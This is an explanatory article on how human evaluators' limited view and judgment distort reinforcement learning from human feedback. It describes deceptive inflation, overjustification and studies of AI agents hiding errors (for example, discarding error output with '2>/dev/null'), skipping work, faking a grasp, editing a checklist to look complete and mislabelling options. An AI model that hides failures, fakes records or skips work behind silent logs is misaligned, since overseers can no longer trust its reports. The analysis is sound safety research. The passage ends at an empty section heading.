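# Limits of human evaluation in reward learning

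## What reward learning asks of a human evaluator

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that work out what an AI system should aim for from data about people's judgments or behaviour, instead of using a scoring formula written by hand. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. This works for games that keep a score, but not for tasks where nobody can write a scoring formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can base a reward on the robot's sensor readings, but a formula that only roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well without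 satisfying the designer. The paper's solution is to have people watch the behaviour and judge it.

The method became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now one of several stages of training that follow a language model's initial training on text. Developers first teach the model a question-and-answer format. They use human preferences to train style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and automatic rewards in fields such as mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the preferences without a separate reward model, so errors in human judgment affect it too.

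### From a judgment to a trained policy

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in a web application. A trajectory is the record of every state the agent was in and every action it took during one run, from the first file it opened to the last edit it saved. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy based on the judgments of a person, called the evaluator. Companies employ many evaluators with different tastes, but most of the theory below treats them as one person with stable values.

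The current policy first produces a batch of trajectories, and the evaluator picks the better of two. Christiano and colleagues tested this on Atari games and simulated robots. They gave contractors a task description of a sentence or two, then showed them pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

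Researchers use the evaluator's answers to fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to a stretch of behaviour. They adjust the network until the differences between its numbers predict the evaluator's choices as well as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy, using the reward model's output in place of the game score. The evaluator compares some of the new policy's trajectories, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to collect comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

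People in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and 30 minutes to five hours of human time was enough for most of the standard tasks. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for backflips by hand. So little feedback is enough because the reward model learns from it and scores the rest of the agent's behavior. For the same reason, if an evaluator consistently makes a mistake when comparing pairs, the reward model can repeat it on every similar trajectory.

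With language models, the items are whole responses to a prompt. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the reward model is a language model with a small added component that produces a single score for the prompt and response together.

Some developers of coding agents have stopped asking users for explicit comparisons and instead infer their judgments from what they do. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly in this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' reactions into reward signals and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. It tested the results partly by tracking whether the agent's edits stayed in the codebase and whether users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. This is the company's own account, and it is open about failures. At one point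 Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The engineers saw on a graph that the editing rate had dropped, and they changed the reward. No such graph would reveal a security hole that the user overlooks, because the user leaves the flawed edit in place and it produces the same signal as a sound one.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a complete outcome. They think the feedback will be rarer but "crisper". Whether it is crisper depends on how much of the outcome the user can take in.

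### From choices to numbers

To get from choices to values, a designer needs an assumption about how a person with given values chooses. Write ξ for a trajectory and G(ξ) for its return, meaning its true value to the evaluator. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann choice model, which in this setting amounts to the Bradley–Terry model that statisticians use for paired comparisons. The probability that the evaluator picks a trajectory with return G over one with return G′ is

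P = σ(β(G − G′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The positive constant β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses the better option, from almost at random when β is near zero to almost every time when β is very large. Equivalently, the odds P/(1 − P) equal e^(β(G − G′)), so they grow exponentially with the advantage in return.

Inverting the formula gives the return difference implied by an observed preference rate. Suppose the coding agent has fixed the bug in two ways, run A and run B, and over many repetitions the evaluator picks A 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7, which is close to e. With β = 1, the return of A is therefore about 1 higher than that of B. A difference of 2 would produce an 88% preference, and a difference of 3 would produce 95%. The unit of return has no meaning by itself, since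 with β = 2 the same 73% would correspond to a difference of 0.5.

People do not follow this curve exactly. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This adjustment raises the inferred gap only slightly for a 73% preference, to about 1.13, but raises it from 2.75 to about 4.5 for a 94% preference. The inferred gap depends more on the designer's assumption about error as the preference gets stronger.

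### What comparisons reveal under ideal conditions

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons can determine the return function up to an additive constant. This holds if the evaluator follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, judges trajectories by their true returns, and compares every pair of possible trajectories often enough to reveal the exact choice probabilities. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the result and explains that σ never takes the same value twice, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return.

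If the evaluator prefers B to a third bug fix, run C, 88% of the time, the gap in return between them is 2. Setting A's return to 0 then puts B's at −1 and C's at −3. The gap of 3 between A and C predicts that the evaluator will prefer A to C 95% of the time, which further comparisons can check. The 0 for A is arbitrary, because returns of 5, 4 and 2 fit the evaluator's choices equally well.

The missing constant does not change which policy is best. Reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average return over the trajectories they produce, and adding 5 to every return adds 5 to every policy's average. Many different step-by-step reward functions can also add up to the same returns. The comparisons cannot distinguish these functions, but within the same environment they all have the same best policy.

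As Skalse and colleagues stress, the result depends heavily on the shape of the evaluator's errors. An evaluator who never made a mistake would reveal less. Flawless comparisons of A, B and C give only their order, A over B over C, which is not enough to choose between options when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent can either produce B for certain or try a method that yields A half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C have returns of 0, −1 and −3, the method averages −1.5, and B is the better choice. If C's return were −1.5 instead, the method would average −0.75 and beat B, although the order of the three would be the same. How often the evaluator wavers distinguishes the two cases.

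Human choices rarely fit the Boltzmann model perfectly, and no dataset is infinite. Lang and colleagues say that the model is false in practice, but they use it as an optimistic assumption because they expect the problems that arise under it to be at least as bad with real people. On this reading, the identifiability result is an upper limit on what comparisons can achieve. It also assumes that the evaluator's choices follow the true returns of the trajectories, but people can only choose based on what they see and understand.

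### Three obstacles to asking for the value directly

If the goal is to learn G, the most direct plan would do without comparisons altogether. Show the evaluator every trajectory, ask for its value as a number, and train the policy on the answers. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from this naive plan and list three things in its way:

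1. The evaluator may not have access to the full trajectory, or to all trajectories. In the coding case the evaluator reads only the summary that the agent writes at the end, and never sees the commands or the edited files.
2. Even with the full trajectory in view, the evaluator may lack the capacity to work out the properties that matter. Lang and Forré mention an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a reader may be unable to check for correctness. The evaluator of the coding agent would miss a vulnerability even when reading the code.
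3. Even with every relevant property known, the evaluator may not have enough access to his or her own values to turn those properties into a number. The evaluator of the bug fix likes fast code and simple code, and cannot say how much speed is worth a loss of simplicity.

Removing one obstacle still leaves the next. An evaluator who is given the full code still doesn't detect the vulnerability, and one who learns of it from an expert still has to decide how to weigh speed against simplicity. The comparisons used in ordinary RLHF address only the last obstacle, by letting a person express a trade-off without stating it. They don't help with what the person cannot see or cannot judge.

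### Features, beliefs and two return functions

Lang and Forré provide notation that keeps these failures apart. A feature is a property of a trajectory that matters to the evaluator, such as simplicity. For each trajectory ξ, the list λ(ξ) records how strongly each feature is actually present, whether or not anyone is able to tell. The reward object R holds the weight that the evaluator implicitly gives to each feature. Multiplying each strength by its weight and adding up the products gives the return:

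G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩.

The angle brackets stand for this multiply-and-add operation.

What the evaluator works from is an observation o, which may be a summary, a video or the trajectory itself. The feature beliefs ε(o) record how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present. Applying the same weights to the beliefs gives the observation return function, the value that the evaluator assigns to what he or she was shown:

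G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

Both formulas use the same weights, so the framework allows an evaluator to be wrong about what happened but not about what is good. The theory also assumes that value is a weighted sum of features, so if a vulnerability matters only in code that faces the internet, "vulnerable and exposed" has to be a feature of its own. Any notion of value can be written this way by taking "goodness" as the only feature, but doing so teaches us nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning also fits the framework. Its features are the individual steps from one state to the next, and a step's strength is the number of times it occurs, with later occurrences counting for less if the designer discounts the future.

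Suppose the evaluator's weights and the facts about the three bug fixes are as follows. The numbers are invented to match the preferences above. For runs B and C, the evaluator's beliefs match the facts, so one column shows both.

| Feature | Weight in R | Run A, actual | Run A, believed | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed gained | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
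| Simplicity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vulnerability | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | | G = 0 | G_O = 5 | 4 | 2 |

The evaluator reads in the summary of run A that the bug is gone and that the program is faster, though more intricate. The summary does not mention the vulnerability, so the evaluator assumes there is none. Run A therefore looks worth 5 and run B looks worth 4, and this gap of 1 produces the 73% preference for A. Run A's true return is 0. An evaluator who knew of the vulnerability would see a gap of −4 and pick A less than 2% of the time. A reward model that fits the actual choices ranks the worst of the three runs first, and training on it pushes the policy towards fixes like A. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where a policy comes to look better than a reference policy and the evaluator also overestimates it more.

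In this example, giving the evaluator the code for run A does not change the result. The evaluator now observes the complete trajectory but does not recognise the vulnerability in it, so the belief stays at 0 and the preference at 73%. A designer could not tell from the feedback alone whether the evaluator needed more access or more competence.

The trade-off that the evaluator could not state does come out of the comparisons, provided the designer knows the features and the evaluator's beliefs about them. The preference for A over B means that twice the weight of speed, minus the weight of simplicity, equals 1. The preference for B over C means that the two weights add up to 2. Only a weight of 1 for each satisfies both equations. (In most of their paper Lang and Forré skip this step: they assume that the evaluator can report G_O as a number, and they treat choices in an appendix.)

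The weight of the vulnerability does not appear in either equation because the evaluator believed the vulnerability was absent from all three runs. The evaluator would have made the same choices with a weight of +5 as with −5. Lang and Forré call this remaining freedom in the return function the "ambiguity".

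## When the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did

The evaluator of run A was certain that the code had no vulnerability, and was wrong. An evaluator who knows that the record is incomplete will more often be unsure and consider several possibilities. If a coding agent's log doesn't mention the test suite, the agent may have skipped the tests, or run them and discarded the output. Lang and colleagues study this situation, which they expect to become the default as agents do more of their work in the background. Their example is ChatGPT's web browsing in 2023, when users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages behind them, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback.

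### What standard training learns from a partial record

Write o(ξ) for the observation that a trajectory ξ produces. Assume for now that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same trajectory always produces the same observation. Different trajectories may still produce identical observations, and this is where the trouble starts. An evaluator who sees o assigns a probability B(ξ | o) to each trajectory that could lie behind it. Lang and colleagues allow any beliefs at all, sensible or not, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The observation is then worth its average return under those beliefs:

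G_O(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) · G(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ.

This is the observation return function introduced above. Averaging the strength of each feature over the same probabilities gives the feature beliefs ε(o). Because a return is a weighted sum of features, taking the weighted sum of these beliefs gives the same number as averaging the returns directly.

The evaluator now compares two observations and follows the Boltzmann model, using these averages in place of the true returns. The probability of preferring ξ to ξ′ is

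P = σ(β(G_O(o(ξ)) − G_O(o(ξ′)))).

Standard RLHF ignores the middle step. It treats the evaluator as someone who saw both trajectories in full, and looks for a return function G̃ that satisfies P = σ(β(G̃(ξ) − G̃(ξ′))). Inverting σ as before gives

G̃(ξ) − G̃(ξ′) = G_O(o(ξ)) − G_O(o(ξ′)).

If we fix ξ′ as a reference and let ξ vary, the learned return G̃(ξ) equals G_O(o(ξ)) plus a constant, so the algorithm has learned how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator. More comparisons won't correct this, because the derivation already assumes unlimited data.

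Let J(π) be the average true return of the trajectories that a policy π produces, and let J_obs(π) be the average of G_O(o(ξ)) over the same trajectories. The designer wants the policy with the highest J, but the next step, reinforcement learning, produces the one with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

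The evaluator can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_O(o(ξ)) − G(ξ)),
E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_O(o(ξ))).

Run A, which looked worth 5 and was worth 0, has an overestimation error of 5 and an underestimation error of 0. Averaging each error over the trajectories a policy π produces gives the policy's average overestimation error, Ē⁺(π), and average underestimation error, Ē⁻(π).

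In this notation, a policy shows deceptive inflation when its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher than a reference policy's. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive because the policy systematically causes false beliefs while training optimizes for a good appearance rather than the truth.

Overjustification means that, compared with the reference policy, the evaluator underestimates the agent less (lower Ē⁻) but the agent also achieves less (lower J). Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week to talk to an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work leaves the adviser better informed, but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

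Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these are the only two ways to go wrong (Theorem 4.5). Suppose observations are deterministic. Let π\* be a policy that maximizes J but not J_obs, and let π_obs be a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J. Then π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to π\*.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors of a trajectory is above zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_O(o(ξ)) − G(ξ). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

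Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Replacing π\* with π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side must increase by the same amount, so Ē⁺ must rise or Ē⁻ must fall. A rise in both Ē⁺ and J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in both Ē⁻ and J is overjustification.

By the same equation, the true return lost by training on appearances can't exceed the increase in Ē⁺ plus the decrease in Ē⁻. The loss is therefore small if the evaluator's errors are small on both policies.

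The condition that π\* must not also look best excludes a case that matters in practice. Suppose two versions of a bug fix have identical summaries, but one is sound and the other has a vulnerability, and the evaluator takes both for the sound one. The two versions tie on J_obs, so the feedback favours neither. If training happens to end with the vulnerable version, the evaluator is badly misled, but neither definition applies because J_obs has not risen and Ē⁻ has not fallen.

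The size of the evaluator's error is also a weak indicator of whether a policy is good. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best action leaves the same record as a disastrous one. The trained policy avoids both and takes a mediocre action, which the evaluator slightly underestimates. In another case, the evaluator overestimates the chosen action, but it is still the best one available.

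Luck in the starting state can also distort what the agent learns. An episode may begin in a bad state through no fault of the policy, and a useful step may reveal this to the evaluator. An agent trained on how its behavior looks to the evaluator learns to skip that step. For example, a coding agent that inherits a corrupted database could learn not to run a worthwhile repair, because the repair would reveal the corruption. If the starting state is unusually good, the agent instead learns to take a harmful step to reveal it.

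### When hiding an error becomes the best policy

Lang and colleagues work through a small example. An agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can attempt the CUDA installation with normal logging, which records success and failure, or add the shell instruction "2>/dev/null", which discards error messages. It can also stop after installing the drivers.

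The drivers are worth 1 and a successful CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, or 5 + r if the agent hides the failure, where r measures how much the evaluator minds the hiding. The installation succeeds with probability p.

Consider a log that confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried, failed and hid the error, for a return of 1 − (5 + r). Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability that he or she gives to the hidden failure. The log then looks worth

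(1 − h) · 1 + h · (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

If the installation succeeds, both ways of attempting it produce the same log and the same return of 11. They differ only when it fails. A visible failure looks worth 1 − 5 = −4, while a hidden one looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding errors therefore looks better than logging them whenever 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. An evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance that a silent log conceals a failure will still train the agent to conceal failures, because an admitted failure always scores −4, while a silent log might have an innocent explanation. If r rises to 5, the threshold drops to 50%. To bring it down to 10%, the evaluator would have to mind the hiding nine times as much as the failure (r = 45). The threshold does not depend on the probability of success.

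The averages below use r = 1. The first pair of columns has a success rate of 50% and a suspicion of 50%, and the second has a success rate of 10% and a suspicion of 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | J (p = 0.5) | J_obs (h = 0.5) | J (p = 0.1) | J_obs (h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attempts CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| attempts CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |
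| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

In the first case, normal logging is truly the best policy, but training selects the policy that hides errors. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation here because its overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for normal logging.

Making evaluators more suspicious helps when the installation has a 50% chance of success, because training selects normal logging once h passes 5/6. In the second case, the installation will probably fail. Attempting it is worthwhile only if 10p − 5(1 − p) is positive, so the agent should stop when the success rate p is below one third. But a very suspicious evaluator mistakes the silent log of an agent that stopped for a concealed failure. Training therefore selects the attempt with normal logging, which usually fails visibly and loses 3.5 in true return compared with stopping. This is overjustification because the evaluator's underestimation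 error falls from 5.4 to 0.

If the evaluator were less suspicious, training would instead select an agent that hides its errors. As long as the installation has any chance of success, training would not select an agent that stops, however suspicious the evaluator is. An agent that stops always leaves the ambiguous log, while an agent that hides its errors leaves that log only when the installation fails and otherwise leaves a log showing success.

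### When quiet success looks like no work

The second example reverses the problem, because normal logging records only errors, not successes. The agent has installed the programming language Python and should now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The reward is 5 for success and −1 for failure. A verbose option also records success, but it produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, so using it lowers the reward by r.

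If the log contains nothing about NumPy, the agent either installed it quietly or never tried. Let d be the evaluator's trust, meaning the probability he or she gives to the quiet success. Counting from the point where Python is in place, the three policies look as follows to the evaluator:

- Skipping NumPy always produces the silent log, so it looks worth 5d.
- Verbose logging hides nothing and looks worth what it is: p(5 − r) − (1 − p).
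- Normal logging looks worth 5dp − (1 − p).

The last expression is lower than 5d whenever the installation can fail, so training never selects normal logging, even when it is the best policy. With a 50% success rate and r = 1, the true averages are 2 for normal logging, 1.5 for verbose logging and 0 for skipping. The choice between verbose logging and skipping depends on whether 5d exceeds 1.5, so the threshold is a trust of 30%.

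At 90% trust, training produces an agent that never installs NumPy and looks worth 4.5 to the evaluator. At 10% trust, it produces an agent that pads the log to prove that it did the work. Complete trust would be accurate for a well-behaved agent, because a silent log always means success under normal logging, but it also lets an agent gain by skipping the work.

This example also shows that the term "overjustification" can apply even when the agent has justified nothing. At a trust of 90%, the evaluator slightly underestimates normal logging, by 0.25 on average, but does not underestimate skipping. Because skipping also has a lower true return, it counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation.

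Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds in simulation. They calculated the choice probabilities of a synthetic evaluator, fitted a reward to each state by logistic regression, and computed the best policy for the fitted reward. They fixed the success rate at 50% and varied the penalty r and the evaluator's belief. In the CUDA example, the policy switched exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy example also matched the theory, except in four cases where the agent used verbose logging instead of skipping the installation as predicted.

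The simulations confirm that the effect survives an actual fitting procedure. They can't confirm the account of human judgment, because the evaluator in them is the same formula that the theory assumes. (In other simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's beliefs, which restored the best policy in three of four cases.)

### Cases from trained systems

The best-known case, which is much older than the theory, comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked nearly the same as grasping from that single angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

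The lines changed the observation so that a real grasp and a false one no longer looked alike. The fix depended on someone noticing the trick and on working in a simulation, where lines could be drawn. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the robot faked a grasp, so the case only illustrates the problem.

Lang and colleagues cite Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) as evidence that language models can learn similar behaviour. In one of its test environments, a model edited a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. This goes further than discarding an error message, because the model creates a false record. The researchers built the environments so that such tricks would earn reward, so the result shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often ordinary training does.

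Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and they set aside the case of an AI that reports outcomes to its user. Their example is a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures the owner that the savings are growing. Coding agents that summarise their own work already report outcomes to their users. The proof can still cover them if the summary's text counts as part of the state. But an agent can learn to write whatever summary looks best, whereas a log records at least some events automatically.

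*Gradient Routing* (2024) addresses limited oversight by changing the training method. It tests the method in a 5×5 grid where an agent can end an episode on either of two squares, Diamond and Ghost, and the overseer only sometimes has a label for which one it reached. Gradient routing sends updates from labelled Diamond episodes to one module and updates from labelled Ghost episodes to another, whereas ordinary training lets every update change the whole network. Unlabelled episodes still contribute to learning. After training, the developer can steer the agent towards the wanted behaviour by choosing the module.

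The researchers compared this with two baselines trained on the agent's behaviour alone. They report that their approach produced a capable policy that does not exploit the gaps in the labels. The approach needs some episodes in which the overseer can tell the two outcomes apart, and results from a tiny grid are weak evidence about coding agents. None of these cases measures how often a deployed agent's reports differ from its logs.

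### What the result depends on

The argument needs deterministic observations only for the step showing that standard training maximises J_obs exactly. Suppose a fault cuts off a run's log half the time, making the run look worth 0 instead of 4. Compare it with a run that always looks worth 0. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the first run 98% of the time when its log is complete and 50% of the time when it is not, or 74% overall. Standard training converts 74% into a difference of about 1.05, although the average difference in appearance is 2, so it no longer maximises J_obs exactly. The equation linking the two errors to J_obs and J still holds, and so does the conclusion for any policy that raises J_obs at the expense of J.

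The problem depends more on the assumption that the evaluator does not know the policy. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal evaluator who knows exactly how the agent behaves and how the environment works, and who reasons perfectly about probabilities. For that evaluator, J_obs equals J, and the problem disappears. This evaluator would give correct feedback on average without looking at any log, by working out what the policy tends to achieve.

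In the CUDA example with r = 1, the ideal evaluator would value a silent log at −5 if it came from the agent that hides errors and at 1 if it came from the agent that stops. An ordinary reward model can't give the same log both values, because it learns a single score for each trajectory and applies that score to whatever policy comes next.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that a person can form calibrated beliefs, meaning beliefs that match the actual frequencies, without knowing the agent's policy. The person can start from calibrated probabilities over possible policies and update them. If the agent changes between rounds, the person only needs to know its first policy and the rule by which it changes. These beliefs remain calibrated even when the agent withholds information, although they become less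 certain.

The requirement is still hard for a real feedback scheme to meet. A team could audit complete logs to find out how often silence hides a failure, and tell the evaluators. But training would then change the audited policy, so the figure could become wrong.

Another objection is that the Boltzmann model matters little here, since it only converts choices into numbers. If evaluators could report G_O directly for every observation, training would still maximise J_obs. Two trajectories with the same observation must receive the same score, so no scoring of observations can make an agent prefer the better trajectory.

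The objection is correct, and an example in the appendix to Lang and colleagues' paper supports it. In the software version of the example, an agent can make a thorough repair, make a superficial repair, or fail openly. The two repairs leave identical records, but an attempt at the thorough one occasionally ends in an open failure. If evaluators prefer records of repairs to records of failures, training selects the superficial repair, because it never fails openly. If they prefer records of failures, training selects failing on purpose. Training never favors the thorough repair, although it is actually the best option. The example's only assumption about how people choose is that the probabilities of preferring one record and of preferring the other add up to 1.

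So a better model of human choice would not remove the difficulty. Beyond the impossibility itself, Lang and colleagues describe what form the failure takes and how it changes with the evaluator's beliefs. For instance, the CUDA threshold depends on the evaluator's suspicion and values, but not on β.

### Withholding information is not always a failure

Emmons and colleagues show that the rule "an agent should never reduce what the evaluator sees" is too simple. They study assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal that only the person knows. The assistant has to learn the goal and act on it. It succeeds when things turn out well for the person, whether or not its work looks good.

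This difference can reverse the incentive to hide errors. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine with logging off, and has a 50% chance of success. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to withhold anything to achieve the best result.

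An assistant may have to hide some information from a person in order to convey something only the assistant knows. Suppose the person is choosing from a list of ten versions of CUDA, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the other software. The assistant can influence the choice only by removing versions from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible ones, so that any version the person picks will work. This single action, considered alone, leaves the person with less information than the complete list. But as a policy it gives the person more information, because anyone who knows the assistant's rule can infer that every remaining version is compatible.

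Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the policy as a whole does not withhold information, although sometimes every optimal solution includes individual actions that do. The result depends on the person knowing the agent's policy, which the evaluator in ordinary RLHF does not. Someone assessing a feedback scheme can't establish deception from a filtered log alone. They also have to find out what rule the agent filters by and whether the evaluators know it.

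The assistant doesn't need to do such filtering if it can tell the person which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is enough in practice, because reading messages takes effort and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other. In their experiments, a person chose between products, and the assistant could communicate only by hiding some of the information about them. This let the assistant convey what it knew, but the person lost the information that was hidden. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide.

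In a more troubling example, an assistant mislabels a computer to learn what a person wants. She is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, and it doesn't know which she prefers. It can find out by falsely labelling one of the two computers as a graphics machine and seeing which she picks. If she simply picks what looks best to her, the assistant's best policy includes this false label, which interferes with her information even when the policy is judged as a whole. Two-way communication removes the incentive because she can state her preference.

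The last incentive comes from human error, and here the Boltzmann model does matter. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so someone who reads the summary expects the right setting to be worth 4. With β = 1, that person chooses correctly 98% of the time and gains 3.93 on average. Someone who reads the manual has more information but gains slightly less, 3.86 on average, because they choose correctly almost every time when the right setting is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1.

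## When the evaluator cannot judge what is in full view

Even if the coding agent hides nothing, an evaluator can read all of the code and still miss a vulnerability, as in run A. In Lang and Forré's notation, the feature beliefs ε then differ from the actual feature strengths λ even though the evaluator observes the whole trajectory.

Most of the mathematics for partial records carries over, and training can still prefer a worse policy because the evaluator overestimates it more.

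The source of the error is different, though, because evaluators here see the complete trajectory but can't always work out what follows from it. A perfect reasoner could tell from the text of a proof whether it is valid, whereas even a perfect reasoner could not tell which of two possible runs had produced the silent log in the CUDA example. In one respect this makes the problem easier, because a better evaluator can tell a valid proof from a flawed one.

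How to improve an evaluator depends on why they make mistakes. More time would help someone who has ten minutes to find a flaw that takes an afternoon, but not someone who lacks the skill to find it. A biased evaluator responds to something other than validity, such as length or a confident tone.

In practice these causes mix, because people who can't follow an argument, or can't finish reading it, judge it by how it is written. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers of academic papers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought. This did little harm while good writing took effort, but now that language models produce competent prose on demand, the quality of the prose no longer separates good papers from bad. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

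### Uniform and exploitable errors

Not every mistake misleads training. Suppose a model can write proofs in two styles. Proofs in style A are correct 60% of the time and proofs in style B 40% of the time. The evaluator accepts or rejects each proof, and training favours the style with the higher approval rate. Let q be the share of proofs that are correct, a the rate at which the evaluator accepts correct proofs, and f the rate at which the evaluator accepts flawed ones. Then

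approval = q · a + (1 − q) · f.

Suppose a model's proofs are correct 60% of the time in style A and 40% of the time in style B, and the evaluator accepts 95% of correct proofs in either style. Suppose the evaluator also accepts 10% of flawed proofs in style A but 60% in style B, perhaps because B reads so smoothly that the gaps are hard to notice. Approval is then 0.57 + 0.04 = 61% for A and 0.38 + 0.36 = 74% for B, so training favors B, the style that is wrong more often. If the evaluator instead accepts 30% of flawed proofs in both styles, approval is 69% for A and 56% for B, and training favors A.

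In the second case the errors are uniform, meaning that the evaluator is equally likely to make them in either style. When a and f are the same for both styles, the difference in approval is

(q_A − q_B) · (a − f).

This has the right sign as long as the evaluator accepts correct proofs more often than flawed ones. Uniform errors can't reverse the gap between the styles, but they shrink it, here from 20 percentage points to 13, so the designer needs more feedback to detect it. A policy can exploit the errors in the first case, raising its approval by moving towards outputs on which the evaluator makes more mistakes.

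Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error the evaluator makes. The table adds a third evaluator, who never accepts a flawed proof in style A but accepts 40% of those in style B. The last column assumes an equal number of proofs in each style.

| Evaluator | Flawed A accepted | Flawed B accepted | Approval of A | Approval of B | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly swayed by style B | 10% | 60% | 61% | 74% | 22.5% |
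| Equally fallible on both | 30% | 30% | 69% | 56% | 17.5% |
| Strict on A, lenient on B | 0% | 40% | 57% | 62% | 14.5% |

The third evaluator makes the fewest mistakes but still steers training toward the worse style. A team that chose evaluators by their accuracy on a mixed test set would pick this one.

The first row is also a case of deceptive inflation, because B looks better than A and has a larger average overestimation error. If a correct proof is worth 1 and a flawed one 0, the true averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the average overestimation errors are 0.04 for A and 0.36 for B.

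Wrongly rejecting good work can have the same effect. Suppose the evaluator accepts 10% of flawed proofs in both styles, but correct proofs in style A are so hard to read that the evaluator accepts just 60% of them, compared with 95% in style B. The evaluator then accepts 40% of all proofs in style A and 44% in style B.

Uniformity also may not last. A false-approval rate of 30% describes the flawed proofs the model was writing at the time of measurement. If anything in the text distinguishes the flawed proofs that passed from those that did not, a reward model can learn it, and further training then produces more of the flawed proofs that pass.

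### An experiment with hurried evaluators

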